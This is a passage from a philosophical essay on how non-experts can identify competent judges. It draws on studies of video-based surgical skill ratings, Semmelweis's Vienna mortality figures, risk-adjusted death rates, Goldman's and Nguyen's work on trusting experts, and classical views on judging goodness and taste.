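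Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026), in *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, found no significant link between skill scores and complications in 164 robot-assisted operations on the oesophagus, stomach, pancreas and liver. At least two trained experts scored a video of each operation on a standard scale called GEARS, which gives 1 to 5 points for each of five abilities, such as depth perception and control of the robot. About half the patients had complications, and the odds ratio for a higher score was 1.22 (95% interval 0.81 to 1.84).

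I don't think this is strong evidence that the experts were bad judges. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.86 on a scale from 5 to 25, so the raters gave nearly everyone about the same mark. They also scored only short segments of operations that lasted four and a half hours on average. But whatever the reason for the failure, it should discourage hospitals from ranking their cancer surgeons by such scores.

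### Laypeople who rate surgeons

Surgical researchers have also tested Aristotle's claim about the judgement of the many, though probably for practical reasons. Experts' time is expensive, and a crowd of laypeople can rate a video hundreds of times in a few hours. The researchers hope that the laypeople's individual errors will cancel out.

Early results were promising. In *Measuring to Improve*, Ghani, Miller and colleagues (2016) asked surgeons and laypeople to review videos of robot-assisted prostate removals in Michigan. Both groups consistently ranked the lower-scoring surgeons in the same order. However, the study had no data on patient outcomes, so it could show only that the laypeople agreed with the surgeons who reviewed the videos.

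*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder test. The researchers recruited two surgeons who had each done at least 110 robot-assisted prostate removals, and 149 volunteers from a Danish association of patients who help with research. Both groups watched five-minute clips of 15 doctors doing parts of the operation on a simulator. Five of the doctors were trainees who had never performed robotic surgery, five were robotic surgeons who had never done this operation, and five did it regularly. After each clip, the volunteers gave GEARS scores and said whether they would trust the doctor to operate on them.

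The volunteers said yes in 49% of their ratings of trainees, and in 52% for both the intermediate group and the experienced surgeons. Their scores separated trainees from experienced surgeons in only one of the three parts of the operation. Volunteers with a healthcare education, who included nurses and physiotherapists, gave scores slightly further from the experts' than the other volunteers did. The two surgeons could tell trainees from experienced surgeons, but not trainees from the intermediate group, and one of them tended to mark several points lower than the other.

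The comparison wasn't quite fair to the volunteers, because the surgeons practised with the scale and discussed their scores before scoring began, while the volunteers only read an explanation. Olsen and colleagues did this deliberately, since paid online crowds normally get no training either. They suggest that earlier crowds succeeded because they watched simple exercises, or compared beginners with experts so far apart in skill that anyone could see the difference.

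Training non-expert raters may not close the gap. Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the evaluators*, sent 70 videos of gall bladder and hernia operations to a company that trains non-expert medical staff to give GEARS scores. In the gall bladder operations, trainees averaged 20.21 and practising surgeons 20.25. In the hernia repairs, the averages were 20.45 and 20.46. Across all the surgeons, those who had done more operations tended to score higher, but this was not true among the trainees, whom hospitals most need to assess.

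The company told the researchers that its reviewers agreed with one another at a level above 0.9, though it could not disclose the data. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence that the reviewers can tell good surgeons from bad ones, because reviewers who gave every surgeon a score of about 20 would also agree closely.

The scale may be part of the problem, because experts also struggle when they use general scales on short clips. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, two specialists and more than 30 laypeople scored each of 64 clips from eight operations on the gullet. The researchers had predicted how the scores would relate to measures such as blood loss, operating time and the team's experience. Too few of these predictions held for either group's scores.

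Aristotle was more cautious about crowds than his first answer suggests. He thought the people's perceptions were good enough when combined with those of "the better class", and compared the mixture to coarse food that becomes more wholesome with a little pure food added. Hatzistavrou thinks this comparison conflicts with the chapter's earlier argument that the many, on their own, can outdo the best. The comparison does suggest a more modest role for lay raters, who could pick out the worst-looking videos for surgeons to review. Ghani's results give some support to that idea, but given Olsen's, I wouldn't let a crowd decide that a surgeon is fit to operate.

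### What patients can tell

Unlike these volunteers, patients receive the treatment and live with its effects. They can say whether the doctor listened, whether they are in pain and whether they can climb the stairs. But their satisfaction may not show how good the medicine was.

Patients probably judge a doctor mostly by what they can see. A patient notices that the doctor was in a hurry, but not that she forgot to order a blood test he has never heard of. If he rates her highly, he may be rewarding her good manners. Someone would have to check his medical records to find out whether the treatment was also good.

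Surgeons' ratings have the opposite weakness, because they can miss what the patient wanted. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* found that, a year after gastric bypass, patients of the best-rated surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight, compared with 68.5% for patients of the worst-rated. Diabetes had also cleared up more often among patients of the worst-rated surgeons, in 78.8% of cases against 72.8%. The review of video-based tools notes that the researchers also measured patients' satisfaction, and it records no benefit from higher skill on any of these outcomes.

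A surgeon's skill made complications from a gastric bypass less likely, which is a good reason to want a skilled surgeon, but it had little effect on whether patients lost weight and became healthier, which is why people have the operation. A hospital would miss this pattern if it judged its surgeons only by video or only by whether patients lost weight.

### Counting deaths in Vienna

Outsiders can sometimes understand a result that practitioners have not. In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the first, and midwives and their pupils in the second. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the first clinic, later published the death counts in his book on childbed fever, an infection that killed many women after childbirth.

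From 1841 to 1846, 1,989 women died among 20,042 births in the doctors' clinic, a rate of 9.9%. In the midwives' clinic, 691 died among 17,791 births, or 3.9%. The clinics mostly took new patients on alternate days, so a woman's clinic depended largely on the day she went into labour. Sicker patients therefore probably don't explain the doctors' higher death rate. Women in Vienna knew about the difference, and Semmelweis described them begging on their knees not to go to the first clinic.

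In 1847, a colleague of Semmelweis died after a student's knife cut him during a post-mortem, and his body showed the same signs as the dead mothers'. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying something on their hands from the dissecting room, where the midwives did not work. That May, he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848, the first full year of washing, mortality was 1.27% in the doctors' clinic and 1.33% in the midwives'.

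A colleague watching a doctor deliver a baby would not have spotted the problem, because the colleague's hands were just as dirty. Peer review can identify a surgeon who is worse than her peers, but it is poor at finding a fault they all share. The pregnant women could see the results and were right about which clinic to avoid, but they could not have said why it was dangerous, and it took a doctor to find the remedy.

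### How a table of death rates misleads

Other doctors often send the hardest cases to good surgeons, so a good surgeon can have a higher death rate than a worse one. Few hospitals avoid this problem by assigning patients by the day of the week.

Suppose Dr Hall and Dr Price each operate on 500 patients. Hall is the better surgeon, and most of the very ill patients go to her.

| Surgeon | Deaths among ordinary patients | Deaths among very ill patients | All deaths |
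|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 of 100 (1%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 41 of 500 (8.2%) |
| Price | 8 of 400 (2%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |

Hall lost a smaller share of both her ordinary and her very ill patients than Price did. Yet her overall death rate was nearly twice his, because 80% of her patients were very ill, compared with 20% of his. A patient who chose by overall death rate would pick the worse surgeon. If a newspaper published that rate every year, Hall could improve her position by refusing to operate on very ill patients, who need her most.

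The usual remedy is risk adjustment, which compares each surgeon's deaths with the number expected for patients like hers. Suppose that 1.5% of ordinary patients and 12% of very ill patients die across the region. At those rates, we would expect 1.5 + 48 = 49.5 deaths among Hall's patients and 6 + 12 = 18 among Price's. Hall had 41, a ratio of actual to expected deaths of 0.83, and Price had 23, a ratio of 1.28. These ratios rank the surgeons correctly.

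The circularity returns here, because doctors decide which patients count as very ill. Doctors define the categories, since they know which conditions make an operation dangerous, and the surgeon often writes the notes that place a patient in one of them. If Price describes 100 of his ordinary patients as very ill, his expected deaths rise to 4.5 + 24 = 28.5, and his ratio falls to 0.81. He then looks slightly better than Hall, although the same patients have died.

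An adjustment made in good faith can also go wrong. When Favazza and colleagues tested whether skill scores predicted complications, they adjusted for the length of the operation, along with the patient's age, weight and the stage of any cancer. Each extra hour was associated with about 52% higher odds of a complication. If poor technique makes an operation longer and the extra time harms the patient, adjusting for length hides some of the harm that poor technique does. But a long operation may also mean a difficult case, and Favazza and colleagues had no direct measure of difficulty. In that case, leaving length out would blame surgeons for taking on hard cases. A statistician can explain this problem, but judging how much of the extra time was the surgeon's fault takes surgical knowledge.

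So the layman still depends on doctors, but for much less. He no longer needs them to tell him who the good surgeons are, only which features of a patient, before the operation, make death more likely, and he can partly check their answer. If the formula gives a group of patients across the region a 12% risk, about 12% of them should die, and anyone can count the deaths. Outside auditors can check the surgeon's description of a patient against laboratory results. It also helps to settle the formula before anyone has seen which surgeons' figures it improves.

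Aristotle's educated man would be well suited to run this work, because he understands the medicine but doesn't practise it, so he has no record of patient deaths to protect. Who should have the power to act on the results is a separate question, since identifying a bad surgeon doesn't stop her from operating.

The table below shows whom I would ask about each part of a doctor's work.

| What needs judging | Whom to ask | Main risk |
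|---|---|---|
| Technique in a particular operation | Several surgeons who do that operation and don't know whose video they are watching | The rating may not predict results in other operations, and reviewers may miss faults they share |
| Whether a trainee is ready to operate | Experienced surgeons, with a pass mark tested against patients' results | Lay raters may trust beginners as readily as experts, as they did for Olsen and colleagues |
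| Whether the patient died or had to return to hospital | Anyone with complete records | Deaths may be too rare to say much about one surgeon |
| Whether one surgeon's results are better than another's | A statistician, with medical advice on the patients' risks and audited records | Surgeons may exaggerate how ill their patients were, or the formula may hide the effects of poor technique |
| Whether the patient received the recommended care | Someone with medical training, who need not be in practice | Patients can't miss a test they have never heard of |
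| Pain, daily life and whether the treatment was worth having | The patient | A patient may feel well while something is still wrong |

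## Finding a competent judge without being one

A hospital board can judge a surgeon by her complication rates, even if none of its members can perform surgery. A juror who hears two expert witnesses contradict each other usually has no comparable record of their results. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what such an outsider can do if he has no time to learn the subject and no opinions about it that he trusts. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions with them.

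The outsider can consider the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the outsider's best evidence. He doesn't rank the other four, but the arguments are probably the weakest, because a skilled speaker can make a bad argument sound good.

### Watching two experts argue

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can tell too. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and outsiders can't tell how well they support the conclusion either. So outsiders can rarely accept the conclusion based on the argument itself.

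The listener may still learn something from the exchange. If one witness can answer everything her opponent says, and he can't answer her, she probably knows more than he does. Goldman puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a lawyer can coach a witness to give them.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) thinks even the first sign is nearly useless in disputes such as the one over climate change, because both sides can supply speakers with an answer to everything and an outsider can't tell a rebuttal from something that sounds like one. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. A committee can reduce this problem by asking both candidates about something they couldn't have prepared for, such as a paper neither has seen.

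### Counting the experts who agree

The juror might instead ask how many other experts take each side. Goldman objects that some of them may simply be repeating what others think, like the disciples of a guru.

Suppose an expert accepts 80% of the true claims she considers and 20% of the false ones. Her endorsement of a claim has a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise an outsider's confidence from 50% to 80%. Goldman shows that the value of a second expert's agreement depends on how often he agrees with her when she is right, divided by how often he agrees with her when she is wrong. A disciple always agrees, so his ratio is 1 and the outsider's confidence stays at 80%. The ratio is also 1 if the second expert agrees with her 70% of the time whether she is right or wrong. But if he catches some of her mistakes, and so agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 45% when she is wrong,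 the ratio is 2 and his agreement raises the outsider's confidence to about 89%.

A thousand disciples therefore add nothing to their guru's opinion. If the guru is as reliable as the first expert, and two equally reliable experts who reached their views independently disagree with him, the odds are 4 to 1 that he is wrong. Goldman says he would not tell an outsider to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

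In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle Goldman relies on, that non-independent opinions add no weight. A disciple's agreement with his guru might add some weight if he could choose among gurus and was good at choosing.

In practice, an outsider has trouble telling how independent the experts are. Levy points out that scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and that the right amount of reliance differs from field to field. When climate sceptics dismiss a consensus as groupthink, showing that they are wrong takes a good deal of climate science.

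### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats degrees, licences and professional ratings as another form of agreement. Established experts certify a newcomer when she has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider basic. A credential is therefore about as trustworthy as the people who award it, and a school of astrology could award one in the same way.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks ordinary citizens can identify reliable experts, and suggests ranking them by training and standing. Her ranking rises from a master's degree to a doctorate, then active research, then major grants or awards. She says a web search is enough to find these credentials. Levy replies that long-running disputes have people with excellent credentials on both sides, and mentions that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the people who spread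 doubt about established science.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. If all he knows about two witnesses is that only one has a reason to lie, he should trust the other. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This may overstate the bias, because companies can choose to sponsor studies of drugs that already look good. But it suggests that an unfavourable conclusion from a company's own study deserves attention.

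An outsider will find it much harder to detect a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding. Comparing the experts' interests also fails when each side accuses the other of being bought. Climate sceptics correctly say that scientists need grants, and Levy thinks an outsider who is seriously unsure will struggle to work out how much that need matters.

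### How an expert's answers become checkable

To compile an expert's track record, somebody has to know which of the expert's past answers were right. If only another expert could judge them, the circularity would return. Goldman answers that whether a statement is esoteric depends on a person's position, which can change. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today, only someone who can do the astronomy knows whether the prediction is true. On the day, anyone in Santa Fe who has a record of it can see whether the eclipse happens, without having learned any astronomy.

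Repairs work in much the same way. A car owner can't tell beforehand whether a new part will make his car start, but he can hear whether it does once the mechanic has fitted the part. Goldman adds that the repaired thing should recover faster than it would have if left alone. This condition matters in medicine because most colds clear up whatever the doctor prescribes.

He prefers questions with many possible answers because people can't easily guess them. Someone who guesses the answers to three yes-or-no questions has a one in eight chance of getting them all right. If each question has 20 possible answers, the chance is one in 8,000. It also helps to know how many people were guessing. If 1,000 people toss coins to answer ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right and may be mistaken for an expert.

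A few good track records can support trust in many people. If someone has proved her competence, the people she trained are probably competent too, and her opinion of other experts is worth having. Track records are especially valuable because they give credentials and expert agreement a basis outside the group. But Goldman admits that an outsider can only occasionally get them, and that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look for them.

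Even a clear result may not show whether an expert judged well. Levy notes that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Sometimes experts disagree about what counts as success. Economists and epidemiologists have argued over whether pandemic lockdowns did more good than harm, and researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates.

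### Trusting physicists because reactors work

Some experts never produce anything that an outsider can check. The outsider can sometimes judge them by what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls indirect calibration. Kitcher was describing how scientists rate one another. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with her own. In indirect calibration, she relies on what other scientists think of the colleague, having already calibrated those scientists directly.

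Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, extends this to whole fields. An outsider can't assess particle physics, but he can see that nuclear reactors work and nuclear bombs explode, so he has reason to trust nuclear engineers. The engineers rely on particle physics, so he has some reason to trust that too. Once he trusts the field, he can also give some weight to its licences and its rankings of its own members.

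However, a working reactor is evidence only for the physics its designers used. It would run just as well if physicists were wrong about particles that no reactor produces. Anyone who uses this method should therefore ask which of a field's claims the other field depends on, and whether the prospective judge works on those claims.

### Whether outsiders can use this evidence

Goldman was answering John Hardwig, who held that a layman's trust in experts is blind. Levy thinks Goldman's five kinds of evidence do little to make that trust less blind. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert settles a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence herself, and experts who do this are unreliable. Levy argues that an outsider who tries to work out whether a consensus is healthy, or whether funding has corrupted a researcher, is doing something very similar with even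 less training.

Levy argues that people do use Goldman's evidence, but only to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities trusts the people they employ. A climate sceptic who trusts different institutions can check credentials and funding just as carefully and still believe the wrong people. Johnny Brennan has suggested that outsiders examine how they assess experts, but Levy doubts that this would separate the people who trust well from those who trust badly. He would rather change outsiders' surroundings, so that reliable sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans. He compares this with the way trade associations and stock exchanges helped people do business with strangers.

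Levy's argument is most convincing for long public controversies, but these are unusually hard cases because, as he says himself, disputes with an easily understood track record tend not to last. A company choosing between two forecasters can give both the same 40 questions in January and mark the answers in December. Someone in that position should try to arrange such a test before spending much time comparing the forecasters' qualifications.

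### Cognitive islands

Nguyen sorts fields by whether outsiders can test their results. A field is obvious if an average adult can tell whether its results are successful. Axe-throwing and aeronautical engineering are obvious because anyone can see whether an axe hits its target or a plane stays in the air. A field is subtle if outsiders can't tell whether its results are successful. Nguyen thinks number theory is probably subtle because he can't tell a good proof from machine-generated nonsense. A field is isolated if it isn't linked to any field whose results outsiders can test.

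A field that is both subtle and isolated is a cognitive island. Only competent people there can tell who else is competent, so the expert-only claim is true there of judging competence. Particle physics is subtle but isn't an island, because nuclear engineers depend on it. Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely candidates. Someone with no ear for free jazz can't tell a brilliant solo from a bad one, and no field outside the arts seems to rely on a jazz critic's verdicts. But Nguyen doesn't insist that any field is a perfect island, and he thinks isolation comes in degrees.

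An outsider can also be unable, for a while, to find a competent judge in a field that is only partly isolated, which Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders could not easily check what the bankers were doing. Elijah Millgram, whom he cites, thinks every academic discipline is at least subtle. A dean appointing a professor outside his own field relies on the department's recommendation, and the department often counts the candidate's peer-reviewed publications instead of reading them.

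### Who asks for advice on an island

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that moral experts would be useless even if they existed. He defines a moral expert as someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice. Non-experts can't tell whether the advice they need is good, and the experts who could recognise a fellow expert don't need her advice. Listening to an adviser's reasons doesn't help non-experts, because it takes moral expertise to tell good reasons from bad. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem.

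Nguyen replies that most people who want moral advice are neither experts nor complete novices, and that even experts need help. He describes a teacher who must decide quickly whether to report a student for plagiarism. The teacher's friend Samantha almost always reaches the same moral conclusions as he does, but in moments rather than a month. The teacher can sensibly follow her advice now because he has good reason to think he would agree with it later.

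In another example, a man knows that he is insensitive about race, but he has seen that his friend Jed judges other moral questions well. When Jed tells him that his Halloween costume is offensive, the man believes him and changes it. He can't check Jed's judgement about race directly, but he can check it in neighbouring parts of morality. This is indirect calibration within an island, and it works only if people who judge one part well tend to judge the others well. That needs checking, because surgeons' skill ratings did not carry over from one obesity operation to another.

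People also use advisers to confirm a judgement they have half made. A woman who thinks her husband's remark was cruel may ask a perceptive friend whether she is overreacting. Nguyen adds that most of us are poor judges of our own conduct, so we rely on friends to tell us when we have been rude. If they are good judges and willing to speak up, their silence is mild evidence that we haven't been.

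These replies don't help a complete beginner. Nguyen concedes that Cholbi's argument is stronger for music or macroeconomics, where many people know that they know nothing, than for morality, where hardly anyone does.

### Recognising someone better than yourself

A partly competent person faces another difficulty, which Nguyen calls the agreement problem. If she rates other people by how often they agree with her, she will count every disagreement as their mistake. The best score anyone can get is perfect agreement, which would make them her equal, so she can't identify anyone more competent than she is.

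Nguyen answers that she can also consider how the agreement came about. He gives the example of an academic adviser who keeps challenging a student's views with new arguments, until the student sees his old views as naive. The better arguments always come from the adviser, so the student has reason to think that the adviser knows more. In a second example, a friend shares someone's moral intuitions but explains them far better than he can. In a third, a friend at an exhibition keeps pointing out details that a viewer had missed, and they change how he sees the painting.

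These experiences are some evidence of superior ability, but a gifted charlatan could produce them too. A convert to a cult often finds that his new teacher has better arguments and makes sense of things he had always felt. In all three of Nguyen's examples, the person who is impressed has to judge whether the new argument, explanation or detail is good, so the evidence is only as reliable as that person's own judgement.

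### The missing eye test

Even if each person could find a good moral adviser, they might not be able to agree on one. Nguyen reports Sarah McGrath's observation that morality has no independent test, comparable to an eye examination, that would show whose judgement is faulty. Cholbi asked whether one person could find an expert for himself, while McGrath was concerned with whether people who disagree could agree on a way to identify experts, which Nguyen calls a public licence.

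He thinks this problem can't be solved on a cognitive island where people disagree substantially. Each person must use his own moral judgement to assess the candidates, so people with different moral views will choose different experts. Even if libertarians and progressives agreed on a list of qualified economists, they might still disagree about which to trust. A smaller group with similar views can license experts for its own use, but outsiders have no reason to accept them.

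The two sides might still agree on a procedure, such as each naming one judge and letting those two choose a third. This could give them a decision that both will obey. It would not show either side that the third judge is competent, so an organisation that uses this method should not describe it as a test of competence.

### Runaway echo chambers

Nguyen thinks the main danger on an island is that a person with bad judgement will choose advisers who make it worse. A racist, for example, may pick a more fanatical racist as his moral guide. Nguyen calls this a runaway personal echo chamber, and lists three conditions that create the danger:

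1. A person relies on other experts to check and reinforce his own abilities and beliefs.
2. He uses those same abilities and beliefs to decide who the experts are.
3. He has no check on his own failures, or those of the experts, that works independently of his expertise.

The third condition makes the echo chamber "runaway" because nothing stops it. A bad mechanic who takes advice from worse mechanics will eventually have cars that don't start, but a person with bad moral judgement may never get such a warning.

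If a person's own judgement is wrong more often than right, checking advisers against it more thoroughly makes her more likely to choose a bad one. Suppose a collector must choose between two art advisers who disagree about every painting, one always right and the other always wrong. She judges the paintings herself and picks the adviser she agrees with more often. If she is right 60% of the time, independently for each painting, her chance of picking the good adviser is about 73% with nine paintings and about 98% with 101. If she is right only 40% of the time, her chance is about 27% with nine paintings and about 2% with 101.

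She hasn't been lazy or dishonest, and nobody has misled her. Nguyen contrasts her case with the echo chambers that Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described in their work on conservative American media, where broadcasters taught their audience to distrust other sources. Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?* (2018) is about this social kind and distinguishes it from an epistemic bubble, in which people don't hear the other side. Someone who suspects he is in a bubble can follow unfamiliar sources for a while and see whether they change his mind. This won't work in a social echo chamber, because its members have usually heard the other side's arguments and learned reasons to dismiss them.

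A group can dismiss outsiders without being an echo chamber. Medical researchers ignore most amateur theories of disease, and could not do their work otherwise. An echo chamber rejects people just because they are outsiders, rather than because they are unreliable. But it can also give its members reasons to think that all outsiders are unreliable, so the difference is hard to see from inside.

There is no sure sign of a personal echo chamber on a true island. Someone who meets the three conditions is at risk, but a person with good judgement meets them too, and his advisers seem just as perceptive to him. Trusting everybody equally isn't a promising escape either. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people let everyone influence them without filtering. This worked only if confident people tended to be right. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

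In a less isolated field, a person can look for the third condition by asking whether he has ever stopped trusting an adviser for a reason other than disagreement, such as a failed prediction. If he can't think of a case, he should ask his present advisers for a prediction that someone who distrusts them could check, and write it down. If they can't give one, their agreement with him is weak evidence that he is right.

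### Learning the language without doing the work

An outsider with more time can make himself partly competent. Aristotle's educated layman did this by studying medicine. In *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that a person can also do it by talking with practitioners for long enough to learn to discuss their work as they do, even without being able to do that work. They call this interactional expertise, and contrast it with the contributory expertise of practitioners. Collins acquired his by spending decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves.

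To test the idea, Collins, Evans and their colleagues adapted the imitation game that Alan Turing had proposed for machines. A judge from some group types questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to. If the pretender has interactional expertise, the judge should do no better than chance at telling them apart. The researchers expected colour-blind people to pass well as colour-sighted, because they have heard other people talk about colour all their lives, and colour-sighted people to pass badly as colour-blind, because few of them have lived among colour-blind people. The results fitted both predictions.

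Collins also took the test himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other physicists in the field tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins. The result is impressive for a sociologist, although the test involved only one pretender and one set of questions.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pressed the main criticism, that someone can sound like a practitioner without understanding what a practitioner understands. On this view, much of a practitioner's judgement comes from handling the work, and talk can't replace that. The imitation game doesn't settle this, because it tests whether someone can answer questions about a practice, not whether he can tell good work from bad. A better test would show a would-be judge work of known quality and compare his verdicts with practitioners'.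 The nurses and physiotherapists among the Danish volunteers knew some medical language, but it did not help them rate surgeons.

The game also can't show that a group knows anything worth learning. Experienced astrologers could probably catch an astronomer pretending to be one of them, because astrologers have a shared language too. So before an outsider spends a year learning to talk like the members of a field, he should check that the field gets results, or that another field that gets results relies on it.

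## Judging goodness and art, where the good judge is the standard

An outsider who waits for an eclipse knows in advance what would prove the astronomer right. In morals and art it is less clear what would prove a judge right, and several philosophers have explained it by pointing to the good judge himself. If they then explain who the good judges are by pointing to what is good, the circle is in the definitions:

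1. An act is good if and only if good judges approve of it.
2. A person is a good judge if and only if he approves of good acts and of no others.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gives an example that helps to test this pair. His *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) compares two epics about the same Greek family. Homer presents Ulysses as a model of prudence, although Ulysses seems to enjoy lying and often lies for no reason. In a later epic by the French writer Fénelon, Ulysses's son would rather risk his life than say anything untrue. Suppose one group of judges shares Homer's attitude to lying and another shares Fénelon's.

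If we assume Homer's group are the good judges, the first definition makes a clever lie good. Because they approve of the lie, the second definition then confirms that they are good judges and that Fénelon's group are not. If we start with Fénelon's group, the same two steps give the opposite result. Neither group has contradicted itself or violated either definition.

Any other consistent set of verdicts would fit both definitions equally well. There are 1,024 ways to approve or disapprove of ten acts, and each fits if we call the people who hold those verdicts "good judges". Likewise, the equations x = y and y = x hold for any value of x, as long as y has the same value.

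People can easily miss this because they agree about the general words. Hume points out that everyone praises justice and prudence, since the words themselves imply praise, and that people disagree only about particular cases. An ethics committee therefore learns little from a candidate who says he values honesty, and would learn more by asking him about a particular lie.

Lewis's outsider had a fact to find out, since Ezra Pound either was a good poet or he wasn't. If good acts and good judges are defined only by each other, there is no such fact. To avoid this, someone has to describe one of them without mentioning the other.

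### Lewis on why bad people judge badly

Lewis begins his reply on goodness by qualifying the maxim that only a good man can judge it. He says moral insight can't strictly equal moral performance, because then nobody could feel guilt or aspire to be better. A father who shouts at his children and regrets it that evening is judging himself by a higher standard than he acted on. But Lewis holds that someone who keeps disobeying his conscience eventually blinds it.

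He then gives two reasons why this doesn't apply to poets. The first is that disobeying one's conscience is voluntary, whereas a bad poet is usually trying to write well. The second is that a person can avoid any blindness that comes from writing poetry badly by not writing any, but nobody can abstain from morals. At every waking moment a person is either obeying the moral law or breaking it, so everyone who isn't good must suffer moral blindness.

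The concession about guilt defeats the strict maxim, because the father behaved badly and judged his behaviour correctly. It could still be true that persistent wrongdoers become worse judges, but perhaps only of the wrongs they habitually commit. A cashier who steals from the till may persuade himself that he is borrowing, yet notice at once when a shopkeeper gives him too little change.

Some bad people also seem to recognise goodness and resent it. In the fourth book of *Paradise Lost*, the poem Lewis was introducing, a young angel rebukes Satan, who feels "how awful goodness is", sees that virtue is lovely, and carries on as before. Milton's devil is not evidence about human beings, but the reaction is familiar. An employee who pads his expenses may dislike a colleague because he once saw her return an overpayment that nobody else knew about. He can't be relying on her reputation, so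 he must have recognised her honesty for himself. He would still be a poor choice to judge her, because he might lie about what he saw.

It is also hard to show that wrongdoing blinds the conscience without first deciding what is wrong. Suppose a man thinks it wicked to work on Sundays, does so anyway because he needs the money, and after five years feels no guilt. Someone who shares his old belief will say his conscience has gone blind, while someone who doesn't will say he has got over a superstition. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it wicked to help a slave escape, helps him anyway and expects to go to hell for it. If Huck later stopped feeling guilty, most readers would think his conscience had improved.

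We can avoid some of this difficulty by using wrongs that the wrongdoer condemns in others. If the cashier calls it theft when a colleague takes £20 but borrowing when he does it himself, anyone can see the inconsistency, whatever they think about property. This would support Lewis, but only for judgements in which a person has something to gain.

Lewis contrasts voluntary wrongdoing with involuntary bad poetry, but the contrast doesn't always hold. A hack may knowingly write bad verse for a greetings card, and a parent may beat a child sincerely believing that it will do him good. Lewis says that following whatever understanding one has is "the pledge of progress" in morals. That may be true of someone whose conscience is roughly sound, but an inquisitor who does the same could just persecute people more thoroughly. A bad poet also has a motive for not seeing that his work is bad, since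 it is more pleasant to think the reviewers dull than to agree with them.

Lewis is right that nobody stands outside morals as a non-poet stands outside poetry. But if everyone is a practitioner, everyone has some experience to judge with, which makes it less plausible to reserve judgement for a few. Most people are also good in some ways and bad in others. A generous man who drinks too much may judge meanness well and drunkenness poorly, while his sober, stingy brother may do the reverse, so they could correct each other.

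Lewis's reply explains why the maxim about goodness might be partly true, but not how anyone could use it. A person who wonders whether he is good enough to judge goodness is in the same position as the poet who wonders whether he is a poet.

### Aristotle's measure and Plato's old judge

Aristotle comes closest to making the good person the standard. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.4), he asks whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them, and answers that the good person wishes for what is truly good, while a bad person may wish for anything. In the same way, he says, really wholesome food is the food that suits a healthy body. The good person sees the truth in each case and is, as it were, its standard and measure. In X.5 he adds that the real pleasures are those that seem pleasant to the good person, just as honey's real taste is the one it has for someone without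 a fever.

The circularity objection is that Aristotle seems to describe the good person only in terms that lead back to the good person. A good person has the virtues, and a virtue lies in a mean between two faults, set where a person of practical wisdom would set it. But Aristotle also says that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good.

His best answer is that the measure is like a thermometer, which shows how hot the bath is but doesn't heat it. Aristotle writes that the good person sees the truth, which suggests that the truth is already there to see. On this reading, the first of the two definitions is only a claim that good people are reliable, rather than a definition, so the theory is no longer circular.

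We still need a way to identify the good person, and we lack the kind of independent test that we have for health. A doctor can tell that a man has a fever by feeling his forehead, without asking him how honey tastes. Aristotle's nearest equivalent is his account of human flourishing, but he defines flourishing as activity in accordance with virtue, so we need to know what virtue is before we can use the account. He also says that the activity peculiar to human beings is the use of reason. This standard depends less on already knowing what virtue is, but it excludes very little, because people can reason extremely well when they lie, as Ulysses does.

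Plato makes a stronger claim about bad people in the *Republic* (409), where he discusses judges in a court of law. He says that a bad person can never know both vice and virtue, whereas a good person can, with time and education. A good judge should therefore be old, and should have learned about injustice late, by studying it in other people rather than finding it in himself. A cunning man who has done many wrongs looks clever among people like himself because he knows what to guard against. Among honest people he looks stupid, because he distrusts them needlessly and can't recognise their honesty, having no pattern of it in himself.

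The cunning man could reverse this argument and say that he knows both sides of life while the old judge is naive. But Plato's description contains an outside check. Suppose a suspicious moneylender expects every borrower to cheat him, and 90 out of 100 repay. Anyone can count the repayments and see that he was wrong about 90 of them. In a town where only 20 repaid, he would have been right about 80, which fits Plato's remark that such a man seems wise because he mostly meets bad people.

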